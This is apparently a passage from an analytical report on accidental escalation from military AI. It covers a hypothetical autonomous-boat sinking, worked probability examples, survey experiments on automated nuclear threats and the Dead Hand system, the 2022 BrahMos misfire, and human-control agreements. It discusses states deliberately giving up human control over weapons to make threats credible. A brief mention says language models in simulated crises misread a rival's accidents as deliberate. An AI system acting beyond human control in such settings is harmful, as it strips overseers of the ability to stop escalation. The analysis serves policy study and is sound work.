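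Heller's comparison depends on whether one measures the gap by the number of mistaken attacks that go unpunished or by their share of all mistaken attacks. Suppose human soldiers make 100 mistaken attacks and prosecutors can prove recklessness in ten, while with autonomous weapons there are 40 mistaken attacks and prosecutors can prove recklessness in one. The number that go unpunished falls from 90 to 39, but the share rises from 90% to 97.5%. The number matters more to people who might be killed, while the share is a better guide to whether a commander has reason to fear a trial. If the software also leads to many more attacks, the number that go unpunished may rise too.

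Bo accepts that a gap already exists but not that it is inevitable, and doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors. Most military AI works alongside people, who label its data, set its limits and act on its recommendations. People and software both contributed to the Minab strike, so classifying it as either a purely human or a purely machine error would be arbitrary.

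Recklessness is hard to prove when knowledge is divided among several people. A tester may know the failure rate and a programmer may know the reason for it, while the commander knows neither. Knowledge was divided this way in armies long before AI, and AI played no part in the neglect of the 2019 note about the school.

AI could narrow the gap in one respect, because armies can measure a program's error rate before anyone uses it, whereas they seldom know how often a particular lieutenant mistakes civilians for fighters. The drone commander who has read that the program errs one time in five cannot plausibly claim to have been unaware of the risk. But this gives commanders a reason not to read test reports and armies a reason not to commission them. Requiring whoever authorises a system to sign its test results for the place where it will operate would remove much of that incentive. This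 requirement would not help victims of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, though Heller is right that criminal law does not help victims of blameless human error either.

### What tolerated risk shows about a rival

The grade helps B's assessor predict what A will do next. A navy that made a blameless error will probably fix the fault once it learns of it. A negligent navy may go on making similar errors until someone points them out. A reckless navy already knows about the risk, so another warning may achieve little unless B also makes the consequences of taking that risk worse for A.

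The risks A tolerates also give B a rough idea of A's priorities. Suppose a second supervisor on every shift would cost A $2 million a year and, by A's own estimate, prevent one mistaken sinking every five years. If A declines to pay, it is acting as though avoiding a sinking were worth less than $10 million. B needs evidence that A had made such an estimate, because otherwise the decision shows carelessness rather than how much A values avoiding a sinking. B should also check whether A could find enough trained supervisors.

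B can learn more by comparing the risks A imposes on its own people with those it imposes on others. If A disarms its boats near its own fishing fleet but leaves them armed near B's patrols, it evidently understands the danger and accepts it mainly for other people. If A runs the same risk with its own fishermen, generally poor safety is a more likely explanation than contempt for B.

An Iranian analyst could look at American policy in the same way. The UN mission referred to the US "deprioritisation" of efforts to limit civilian harm, and cited public statements by the president and the defence secretary. Lawfare had urged the American inquiry to consider whether dismantling those safeguards helped make the attack possible. This suggests that Washington would accept a higher risk of killing schoolchildren for the sake of speed, and might do so again in another hurried campaign, but not that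 it wanted to kill them. Maven's new function for re-examining old intelligence suggests greater caution, though it was added only after the strike.

Some governments create uncontrolled risk on purpose to frighten a rival into giving way. They intend the risk, even if they hope nothing will happen.

B should keep its estimate of A's recklessness separate from its estimate that A ordered the sinking. Suppose B learns that A's admirals had known for months about the fault in the boats. An accident then becomes a better explanation of the sinking, and B might lower its estimate that A ordered it from 7% to 3%, but B should also expect more sinkings.

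## Estimating the risk that an incident escalates

B's ministers now know that A probably did not order the sinking, but the sinking could still lead to war. To judge how likely that is, assessors on either side have to combine estimates of how often A's boats will harm someone by accident, how often B will mistake an accident for an attack, how often B will retaliate, and how often the two governments will then prevent further escalation.

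### Routes from an AI failure to escalation

In its brief on AI and military decisions, CSET describes how technical failures could lead to each type of escalation.

Accidental escalation can begin when one side uses AI in an attack or interferes with the other side's AI, because the resulting failures may spread in ways nobody foresaw. For example, if B's hackers try to make A's boats return to port but accidentally corrupt the list of vessels the boats must not attack, they will have made the boats more dangerous.

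A system that is insecure, poorly trained or wrong for the job can give decision-makers bad information, which can lead to inadvertent escalation. The false report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship nearly caused such an escalation.

A state may escalate deliberately even when no weapon has misfired and no report was false. Suppose war already looks likely when state A discovers that an intruder has had access to its boats' software for months. A's admirals no longer know whether they will control the boats next week, so they have a reason to attack today.

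The admirals' fear would have some basis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that other researchers ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The players faced no real consequences for launching, so real governments would presumably do it far less often, but a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command cannot be sure that its rival will hold back.

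CSET does not estimate how often failures lead to each type of escalation, but its examples show that even if A's boats never misfired, A could still face a risk of escalation from bad information and from doubts about its own software.

### When a defensive step looks like an attack

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines how a state can escalate a conflict without realising it. The article applies the political scientist Barry Posen's work to AI. Posen identified three causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the fog of war, and military plans that favour attack.

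In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. Suppose a nuclear power builds AI-guided drones to hunt the missile launchers that threaten its troops. Its rival may fear that the same drones will find its nuclear missiles, and may disperse the missiles or threaten to use them early. The first state considers its drones defensive, so it sees such threats as unprovoked aggression.

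Johnson connects this to a paradox about dependence on technology. A force that relies on digital information becomes stronger but has more to lose if a rival cuts off that information. The rival then has a reason to attack the information systems first, and the force has a reason to fight before that happens.

The fog of war is the confusion that comes from gathering and passing on information during a conflict. Johnson expects the speed and complexity of digital warfare to put commanders under greater mental strain, even with more sensors and better software. Plans that favour attack make this worse, since a commander who must strike early to succeed has less time to check whether a report is true.

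Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, and the Cold War theorist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs. Johnson argues that AI may add rungs and create shortcuts between them, and that rivals may disagree about which rung they are on. If B shoots down one of A's uncrewed aircraft, B may consider this a minor step because nobody died. A will consider it much more serious if the aircraft was watching for a nuclear attack.

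All this is theory and gives no estimate of how likely any of it is. Its most useful claim for an assessor may be that a technology affects the risk of war mainly through what governments believe about it. On that view, drones that cannot find nuclear missiles are still dangerous if the rival thinks they can.

### RAND's checklist

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) turns concerns like these into a checklist for the US Army. The checklist has 15 questions in five categories, some of which count for more than others. It draws on earlier research, Chinese and Russian military thinking, and six historical cases, from the Suez crisis to an American operation in space in 2008.

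The checklist is meant for rating deliberate actions that the United States is considering, but an assessor can ask most of its questions about an accident too. The answers for the sinking in the strait could differ as follows.

| Category | Escalation is less likely if | Escalation is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical context | Relations are calm | B is already in a crisis, and an ally is urging it to hit back |
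| How severe the threat looks to B | The sinking looks like an isolated event | It looks like the start of a larger attack |
| B's interests | The crew survived, in waters that B hardly uses | Eleven sailors died in a strait that B considers its own |
| Chance of a settlement | A is still offering talks | A has just announced that it will never share the strait |
| Nuclear balance | Neither side's nuclear forces depend on the strait | The vessel was guarding B's nuclear-armed submarines |

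A's boat does the same thing in both columns, so to estimate the risk of escalation, A's engineers need to know both the boat's error rate and what B was worried about that week.

Mazarr and colleagues warn that escalatory risk cannot be reduced to a single number, because it depends on perceptions and does not rise in even steps. Certain combinations, such as an urgent crisis in which one side fears for its existence, may be far more dangerous than one would expect from the separate answers. This is a serious objection to any calculation of the risk, but a government with a limited budget still has to choose between options such as better recognition software for its boats and better ways of explaining accidents to its rival. Rough numbers can help it compare the two, even if the total is unreliable.

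### Less forgiveness for machines

An accident can lead to retaliation even if the victim knows it was an accident. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two survey experiments in which US national security experts considered hypothetical crises between states. The experts saw an accident that killed American troops as more deserving of retaliation when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators.

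The experts may have blamed the rival's leaders for fielding such a weapon at all. They may also have feared a repeat, which would be reasonable because A's faulty software is on 200 boats, whereas a navy can remove a careless sailor. The reason matters to A because taking the boats out of service would address the fear of a repeat but might do little to satisfy someone who thinks machines should never have had the weapons.

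A weapon's reputation may also affect the risk of escalation. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people thought these weapons were compared with weapons under human control. However, it measured support for the weapons, not the wish to retaliate after an accident.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had, which could calm a crisis. This caution can only help if the people deciding know that AI was involved, and the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know.

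Later work supports part of this. VCU, an American university, describes two large crisis simulations in which the researcher Whyte gave military and policy professionals no AI, AI as a support tool, or AI with authority to make decisions. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. The second result fits poorly with the earlier experiments, in which experts became more cautious even though the AI only analysed intelligence. The difference may come from the tasks, or from people growing used to AI as a tool.

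The finding about retaliation is the more worrying of the two, and nobody appears to have replicated it. It comes from American experts surveyed before ChatGPT was released, and B's ministers might be more or less forgiving than those experts.

### What ten accidents can add up to

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose B takes 20% of A's accidents for deliberate attacks. It retaliates after 50% of those, and after 5% of the accidents that it recognises as accidents. The chance of retaliation after any one accident is:

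*0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14*

If each accident has a 14% chance of leading to retaliation, the chance of at least one retaliation over ten independent accidents is 1 − 0.86^10, or 78%. The next table shows what happens if one or two of the figures change.

| Change | Risk per accident | Chance of at least one retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 78% |
| Half as many accidents (five) | 14% | 53% |
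| Half as many misreadings (10%) | 9.5% | 63% |
| Retaliation after recognised accidents rises from 5% to 15% | 22% | 92% |
| The same rise, but B never misreads an accident | 15% | 80% |

Halving the number of accidents reduces the risk of escalation more than halving the number of misreadings, because preventing an accident also removes the chance that B will retaliate even after recognising it as an accident. A's engineers may therefore reduce the risk more than B's analysts can, although this depends on the figures. If B never retaliated for accidents it recognised, halving either number would have nearly the same effect.

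In the last row, B's analysts recognise every accident, but the risk is slightly higher than at the start because B has become less forgiving. The rise from 5% to 15% illustrates how much an effect like the one in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments could matter, since B recognises most of the accidents in the example. It is not an estimate from those experiments.

Retaliation also doesn't necessarily lead to war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar chain to study how smaller conflicts could draw great powers into war. They multiply the rate of such conflicts by the chance that great powers get involved and the chance that the conflict then escalates. The last factor is the chance that attempts to de-escalate fail.

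Adding that last step to the example changes the total a great deal. If A and B stop nine out of ten exchanges after the first retaliation, the risk of a wider war is 1.4% per accident and 13% over ten accidents. If they stop only eight out of ten, perhaps because faster weapons leave less time to talk, the risk over ten accidents nearly doubles to 25%.

### Why accidents are seldom independent

In the calculation, B's response to each accident is independent of its responses to the others. In practice, the same mood, ministers and software will influence many of these responses.

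Suppose relations between A and B are either calm or tense for the whole period, with equal probability. The chance of retaliation is 4% per accident in calm times and 24% in tense ones, so the average is still 14%. Over ten accidents, the chance of at least one retaliation is 34% if relations are calm and 94% if they are tense. Unless the assessor knows which applies, the estimate should be the average of the two, 64%, which is well below the 78% from the simple calculation.

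B could also become more likely to retaliate with each accident. If the chance of retaliation is 5% after the first accident and rises by two percentage points with each further one, it averages 14% over ten accidents, and the overall risk is again 78%. But more of the risk comes from the later accidents. After five accidents without retaliation, A's admirals might conclude that B does not mind, even though the chance that B retaliates at least once over the next five is 65%.

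The opposite can happen too, as people get used to accidents. Romania had recorded at least 28 Russian drone incursions by the end of May 2026, and it is not known to have retaliated for any of them. If each had carried an independent 14% risk of retaliation, the chance of no retaliation after all 28 would be about 1.5%. The invented 14% figure is therefore much too high for Romania, which has strong reasons not to fight Russia. Most of those drones killed nobody, so B might react differently to eleven deaths.

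Kempkey and colleagues face the same problem with the ways a small war might become a large one. If these reinforce one another, treating them separately makes the total risk too low. If they share a cause, such as the spread of military AI, an analyst may count the same danger more than once. Kempkey and colleagues list the shared causes but do not estimate which effect is larger, which seems wise given how little data there is.

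### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

So far, A has wanted fewer accidents. The strategist Thomas Schelling described why a state might want its rival to fear one.

A nuclear power can rarely frighten another with a plain threat to start a nuclear war, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the second may give in to end the danger.

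A's permission for its boats to fire on anything within a mile could work this way. Suppose a war would do each side 100 units of harm, while losing the strait would do 5 units to A and 2 to B. B should withdraw if staying carries more than a 2% risk of war, while A would accept a risk of up to 5% to keep the strait. If A creates a 3% risk and B understands this, B should withdraw, and A would keep the strait without firing.

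This can easily go wrong if A has misjudged B. If the strait is really worth 10 to B, B will stay and the risk will continue. A 3% risk of war each month comes to 31% over a year, even if neither government ever decides that it wants one.

After a sinking under such a policy, B's assessor could correctly report that nobody ordered the attack and still mislead ministers about A's policy, because A's command deliberately created the danger.

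A is more likely to be running the risk deliberately if it advertises the danger. A careless navy has good reason to hide the faults in its boats, but a government that uses the risk as a threat needs its rival to know about it. If A's officials spent the spring boasting that nobody could call the boats back in time, the fault looks more like deliberate policy, and A would have little wish to fix it.

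### Automated nuclear threats

Automation could make such threats more credible, because the prospect of retaliation does not deter a computer unless someone programs it to take retaliation into account. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, is a partial precedent. It was built to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the country's leaders, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, so a person still had a part in the decision.

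Schwartz and Horowitz first reported their experiments on this question in *Out of the Loop*, and published the final version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

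| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

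In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. The second study used milder wording that dropped the statement that a computer, instead of Putin, would make the final decision.

The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat at about 39% in both versions, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an automated threat would make it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Reading both versions may also have made the difference between them stand out more than it would in a real crisis.

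In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also note that a real government would have to convince its rival that the system exists, and would have good reason to bluff. Their respondents did not have to judge whether the system was real, because the scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

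An automated launch system is also an odd example of leaving something to chance, because the only element of chance is that it might malfunction. If it works perfectly, it launches when NATO attacks and at no other time. The public saw the possibility of a malfunction, but the MPs, on average, did not think automation increased it. If other policymakers share the MPs' view, they may worry too little about building such a system.

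The experiments concern a publicly announced nuclear threat, so they are only indirect evidence about A's armed boats. But they suggest that a government could gain something by giving up control, at least in the eyes of the people it wants to frighten. A rival's promise to make its weapons safer deserves more doubt if the rival benefits when others think those weapons are unsafe.

### The dispute over accidental war

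Some strategists think people worry too much about accidents. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that inadvertent wars, those that begin without leaders' authorisation, have been rare. Leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iran-backed group killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither attack led to full-scale war at the time.

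The examples from 2024 look less reassuring now, because the United States and Israel launched their war against Iran less than 17 months after the essay appeared. But they started it deliberately, which fits the essay's main claim.

The claim also depends on what counts as an accidental war. A list of wars that began without authorisation will leave out any war that leaders authorised because they mistook an accident for an attack. In the example of the ten accidents, B's ministers order every retaliation. Accidents could therefore cause many wars even if leaders authorised all of them. The Gulf of Tonkin episode shows how this can happen, although the United States might well have entered the war in Vietnam anyway.

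War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* acknowledges that accidents have not often escalated into open conflict, but argues that the risk between the United States and China is higher than the record suggests, partly because the two governments would probably see the same incident at sea or in the air quite differently.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie was more optimistic about how well rivals can judge each other's intentions. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965), he thought it entirely reasonable to assume that governments can usually tell an accidental outbreak of fighting from a deliberate attack. If they can, they should lower their estimates of the risk of uncontrolled escalation and prepare very different responses to the two. Brodie noted that each superpower had come to see the other as less aggressive and reckless than it once had.

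That confidence makes sense for a major offensive, since an army does not cross a border by mistake. But Brodie expected general war, if it came at all, to grow out of smaller regional conflicts, and small incidents are harder to interpret. If an incident involves only one uncrewed boat and one patrol vessel, the wreckage looks the same whether it was an accident or a deliberate attack. In Payne's simulated crises, language models made the error that Brodie thought unlikely by attributing a rival's accidents to its character.

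The risk could still be high even if Brodie is right. If B misread only 5% of accidents instead of 20%, the risk of escalation in the example would fall to about 7% per accident, but the chance of at least one escalation over ten accidents would still be 53%. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from accidents that B correctly recognises. Brodie would reply that a government that recognises an accident should not retaliate at all, but the experts' responses in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that some would want to.

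Near misses are the usual evidence that an incident could escalate. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear first strike. According to *Out of the Loop*, the program was biased because officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union had misread a planned exercise, which should be easier to interpret than an accident.

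A near miss can support either side of the dispute, because it shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. Counting near misses does not settle the dispute. Suppose historians found ten comparable near misses, all of which ended peacefully. If each had a one in four chance of ending in war, all ten would still end peacefully about 6% of the time. The record would be encouraging, but it could not rule out a high risk of war from each incident.

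There is also less time now to stop an incident from escalating. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that a government may fear losing a fast conventional war before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. People under time pressure also rely more on quick intuition. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but one could not expect a similar recovery after a nuclear launch.

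The same article gives reasons to worry less about escalation. Armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. The article predicts that governments will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. This is plausible, but it is least reassuring about states with the weakest nuclear forces and about crises in which AI-guided surveillance makes a rival's submarines or mobile missiles easier to find.

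The long absence of war between nuclear superpowers is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The United States and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would still have been about 46%, so the record is consistent with that risk. Another 50 years at 1% would bring a roughly 40% chance of nuclear war. The record does count against much higher risks. At 4% a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been only about 4%.

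Kempkey and colleagues note that none of the Cold War's proxy conflicts, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, led to a war between the superpowers. They attribute this to constant management of a high risk, which sometimes barely succeeded. That management relied on direct communication and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. Leaders also usually had hours to decide, and enough distance from the forces they backed to restrain them or deny responsibility. The incident in the strait allows less time and less distance, because the crews are forty seconds apart and A's own navy owns the boat.

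## Responding to an incident and preventing a misreading

By dawn, A's staff may know that one of their boats misfired, and B's ministers have an estimate that A probably did not order the sinking. A has to convince B that it was an accident, which a guilty government would also claim. B has to respond while there is still a 7% chance that A ordered it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy that suits one cause can make another kind of incident more likely.

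| Cause of the sinking | What could prevent another | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| A ordered it | B threatens punishment, or defends its vessels well enough to make an attack pointless | If it was really an accident, A sees an unprovoked threat |
| A meant the act but did not see B's line | B states the line privately, in terms that A cannot misread | A learns what B values, and may treat everything short of the line as permitted |
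| The boat or its software failed | A tests the boats in crowded water, makes them hold fire when they lose contact, and has a person check each target | Slower boats are easier to attack |
| A knew of the fault and accepted the risk | B makes the risk expensive for A, for example through sanctions | A hides the next fault |

Stated limits are harder to pass on to software than to sailors. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that a human crew can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. If B announces tonight that it will treat any approach to its submarine tender as an attack, A's admirals will understand, but their autonomous boats will keep approaching the tender until someone changes their instructions.

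Deterrence and accident prevention conflict most directly over alert levels. Suppose B's crews keep their weapons ready and get permission to fire sooner. This halves the chance that A attacks deliberately in the next week, but raises the chance that B's own crews fire on something harmless from 1% to 4%. If B estimates a 4% chance of deliberate attack without the alert, the alert raises the total risk from 5% to 6%. If B estimates 10%, the alert lowers the total from 11% to 9%. The two effects balance at 6%, so an error of a few points in the estimate can lead B to order an alert that increases the total risk. Moving B's vessels further away would reduce both risks, though A might then claim the empty water.

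A similar conflict affects testing. According to CNAS, militaries have historically felt the most pressure to cut testing short just before and during wars, when they fear that a rival will field new weapons first. An accident is also most likely to look like an attack at these times.

### The first hours for the side that caused the harm

A should save the log first, because a boat that restarts may overwrite its last hours of data. A's staff should also copy the sensor recordings, the supervisor's screen and the exact version of the software. They can then run the log through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file. If A sends B that string at 03:30, experts from a neutral country can check months later whether the log has changed since. A could still have forged the log before 03:30, but unless it planned the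 forgery along with the attack, it had little more than an hour to invent something that matched B's own recordings.

A should next deal with the other 199 boats, which may have the same fault if a software update caused the misfire. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* explains that the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for ways to deactivate a system. A should disable the boats' weapons before moving them. B cannot see that a warhead is disabled, but it will see 199 boats turn at once, so A should tell B about the recall before the boats move.

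That makes the call to B urgent even though A has little to tell. The United States set a good precedent on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. He did not need to explain why Israel had attacked.

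A's first message can be just as limited. A could report that one of its boats fired at 02:14, that its command has found no order to fire, that the other boats will turn for port at 04:00, and that it will call again at 05:00. The message should not give a cause. If A blames the software tonight and discovers on Thursday that a supervisor pressed the button, B will conclude that A lied. A may be tempted to blame a person anyway, since experts have reacted more harshly to accidents involving AI.

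### Evidence that A can afford to share

An admission is more believable if it contains something B doesn't already know and can check. B can watch at 04:00 to see whether the boats turn. B can also compare the track A sends with B's own radar recordings, including the stretch where A doesn't know whether B was watching. A staged accident could pass some of these tests, but each extra detail B can check is another chance to catch a lie.

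A has reason to hold back the rest. If it explains that its software confuses patrol vessels with practice hulks, B learns how to fool the boats. A can reduce this risk by sharing what happened without revealing how the software works. It could give B the boat's position, the time of firing, the label the boat gave the vessel and a blurred still from the boat's camera. B would learn a good deal about the sinking from these, but very little about the range of A's sensors.

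For more sensitive questions, neutral inspectors could examine the system on A's premises and give B only yes-or-no answers. They could tell B, for example, whether anyone changed the boat's permissions that week and whether the log matches the string that A sent at 03:30. The inspectors might miss a fault that someone had planted, so their answers would strengthen the case for an accident without proving it. A could give B the technical explanation after repairing the boats.

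### Why governments delay

Governments seldom admit mistakes quickly. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied shooting it down for three days, despite videos and statements from foreign governments indicating that a missile had hit it, and then admitted a human error. After Minab, American officials initially blamed someone else.

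Shame is only one reason governments are slow to admit an accident. The people who know most are often junior officers who expect punishment, so they are slow to report the truth up the chain of command. Lawyers worry that an apology will support a claim for compensation, a ministry that exports the weapon worries about losing customers, and some leaders hope nobody will find out.

A government may also be cautious in good faith, because first reports are often wrong. It can deal with this by contacting the other side once it has established that the weapon was its own, which takes only minutes, and leaving the cause to an inquiry.

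### The first hours for the side that was hit

B's most urgent task is to prevent a second incident. Its crews must be able to defend themselves against a boat that is about to fire, but B should check what its own automated weapons will do if A's boats suddenly change course. Staff should save radar and radio recordings, including those of B's jammers, and someone with authority has to answer the telephone.

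Ministers know that A's boat sank the vessel and can announce it. If they call the sinking an attack by A's government, they will find it much harder to accept an innocent explanation the next day.

Whether B should wait for more evidence depends on how much harm waiting would do. Suppose retaliating for an accident would do 100 units of harm, while waiting a day after a deliberate attack would do 10. Waiting is better unless B is more than 91% sure that the attack was deliberate. But if A might sink the rest of the squadron overnight, waiting could do 300 units of harm, and B should retaliate if it is more than 25% sure.

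B can raise the threshold from 25% to 67% by moving its squadron out of reach, so that waiting would do only 50 units of harm. This is a good reason for B to begin with protective steps it can undo, such as pulling ships back, closing a port to A's vessels or recalling an ambassador. A retaliatory sinking would kill people, which B could not undo if A turned out to be telling the truth.

### India's missile in March 2022

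On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. AI played no part in the launch, but the incident is a rare example of one nuclear power accidentally firing a missile into another.

| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Launches the missile by accident and gives no public warning | Tracks it on radar for a flight of less than seven minutes |
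| 10 March | Makes no public statement | A military spokesman announces that an unarmed supersonic object came from India, and asks India to explain |
| 11 March | The defence ministry blames a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, expresses regret and orders an inquiry | The foreign ministry summons India's senior diplomat in Islamabad |
| 12 March | | Rejects an internal inquiry as insufficient, demands a joint one and asks why India did not inform it at once |
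| 15 March | The defence minister tells parliament that a review of procedures is under way | |
| 23 August | Dismisses three officers for departing from standard procedures | Repeats its demand for a joint inquiry the next day |

India did some of this well. It admitted that the missile was its own and expressed regret, although this hurt its reputation somewhat because it had signed its first export deal for the BrahMos only weeks earlier. But it took two days to say so in public. Bloomberg reported that India did not use the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations, although Indian officers did hurry to shut down other missile systems to prevent more launches. India also changed its explanation. In March it blamed a technical malfunction, and in August it blamed three officers who had not followed procedure. Both explanations could be partly true, but a suspicious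 Pakistani official would have noticed the difference.

Pakistan's response is the better model. Its spokesman described what the radar had shown, including details that India could check, and asked for an explanation before making an accusation. The danger may have been greater than it appeared publicly. Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong.

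Luck did much to limit the danger. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, although it had crossed airspace that airliners use. No second missile followed. The year was also fairly calm, with a ceasefire holding along the line that divides Kashmir. In May 2025, when India and Pakistan were fighting, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and an accidental launch that week would have looked like another attack. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead.

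No agreement between India and Pakistan quite covered the launch. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other before testing ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. India also couldn't have given advance notice of a launch nobody had planned, so Pakistan needed a call immediately afterwards.

### An incidents agreement for machines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of one another, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks. Each navy could complain through the other's naval attaché, and officers from both sides met every year to review what had happened.

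After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, serious incidents became less frequent, and the two navies kept meeting through the tense early 1980s. This is probably the best evidence that such agreements work, though relations were also improving around 1972, and some of the decline might have happened anyway. The rules were most useful to captains who wanted to avoid a collision, and they did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988.

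*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would give states a forum for sharing information about the machine learning systems their militaries deploy, and could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. No governments appear to have signed such an agreement.

The 1972 model suits AI well in one respect, because it regulated what ships did in plain view of each other. B cannot verify A's recognition software, but it can check by radar whether A's boats stay half a mile away. The annual meeting suits AI less well. An admiral can speak to a captain who behaves dangerously, but a software fault may affect the whole fleet within a day and then disappear with the next update. An agreement for autonomous systems would need a way to report faults within hours and a rule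 for how an uncrewed boat answers a radio call.

### What promises of human control cover

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration calls for states to test their systems and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways, which are sensible remedies for accidents. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China and Russia have not, and it does not bind those that have. The Belfer Center describes the wider picture as overlapping, non-binding frameworks with no global agreement. In June 2026 governments were still holding "informal exchanges" on the subject at the United Nations, for which Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was a briefing.

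The statement by President Biden and President Xi in November 2024 was narrower. It affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this partly because it rules out very little that either side is known to want. It would not cover a human decision to launch based on a false warning.

According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from the same interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the strait, A's boat would break the first version by choosing a target alone, but not the second, because sinking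 one patrol vessel is hardly a major operation. The second version would also let a human approve a campaign once and leave thousands of individual decisions to software.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so nobody can settle this by reading the text. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

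### Whether checking can keep pace

Members of the US Congress heard a similar warning on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing notice included the question of how the use of AI in war affects accountability and the protection of civilians. Witnesses were concerned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

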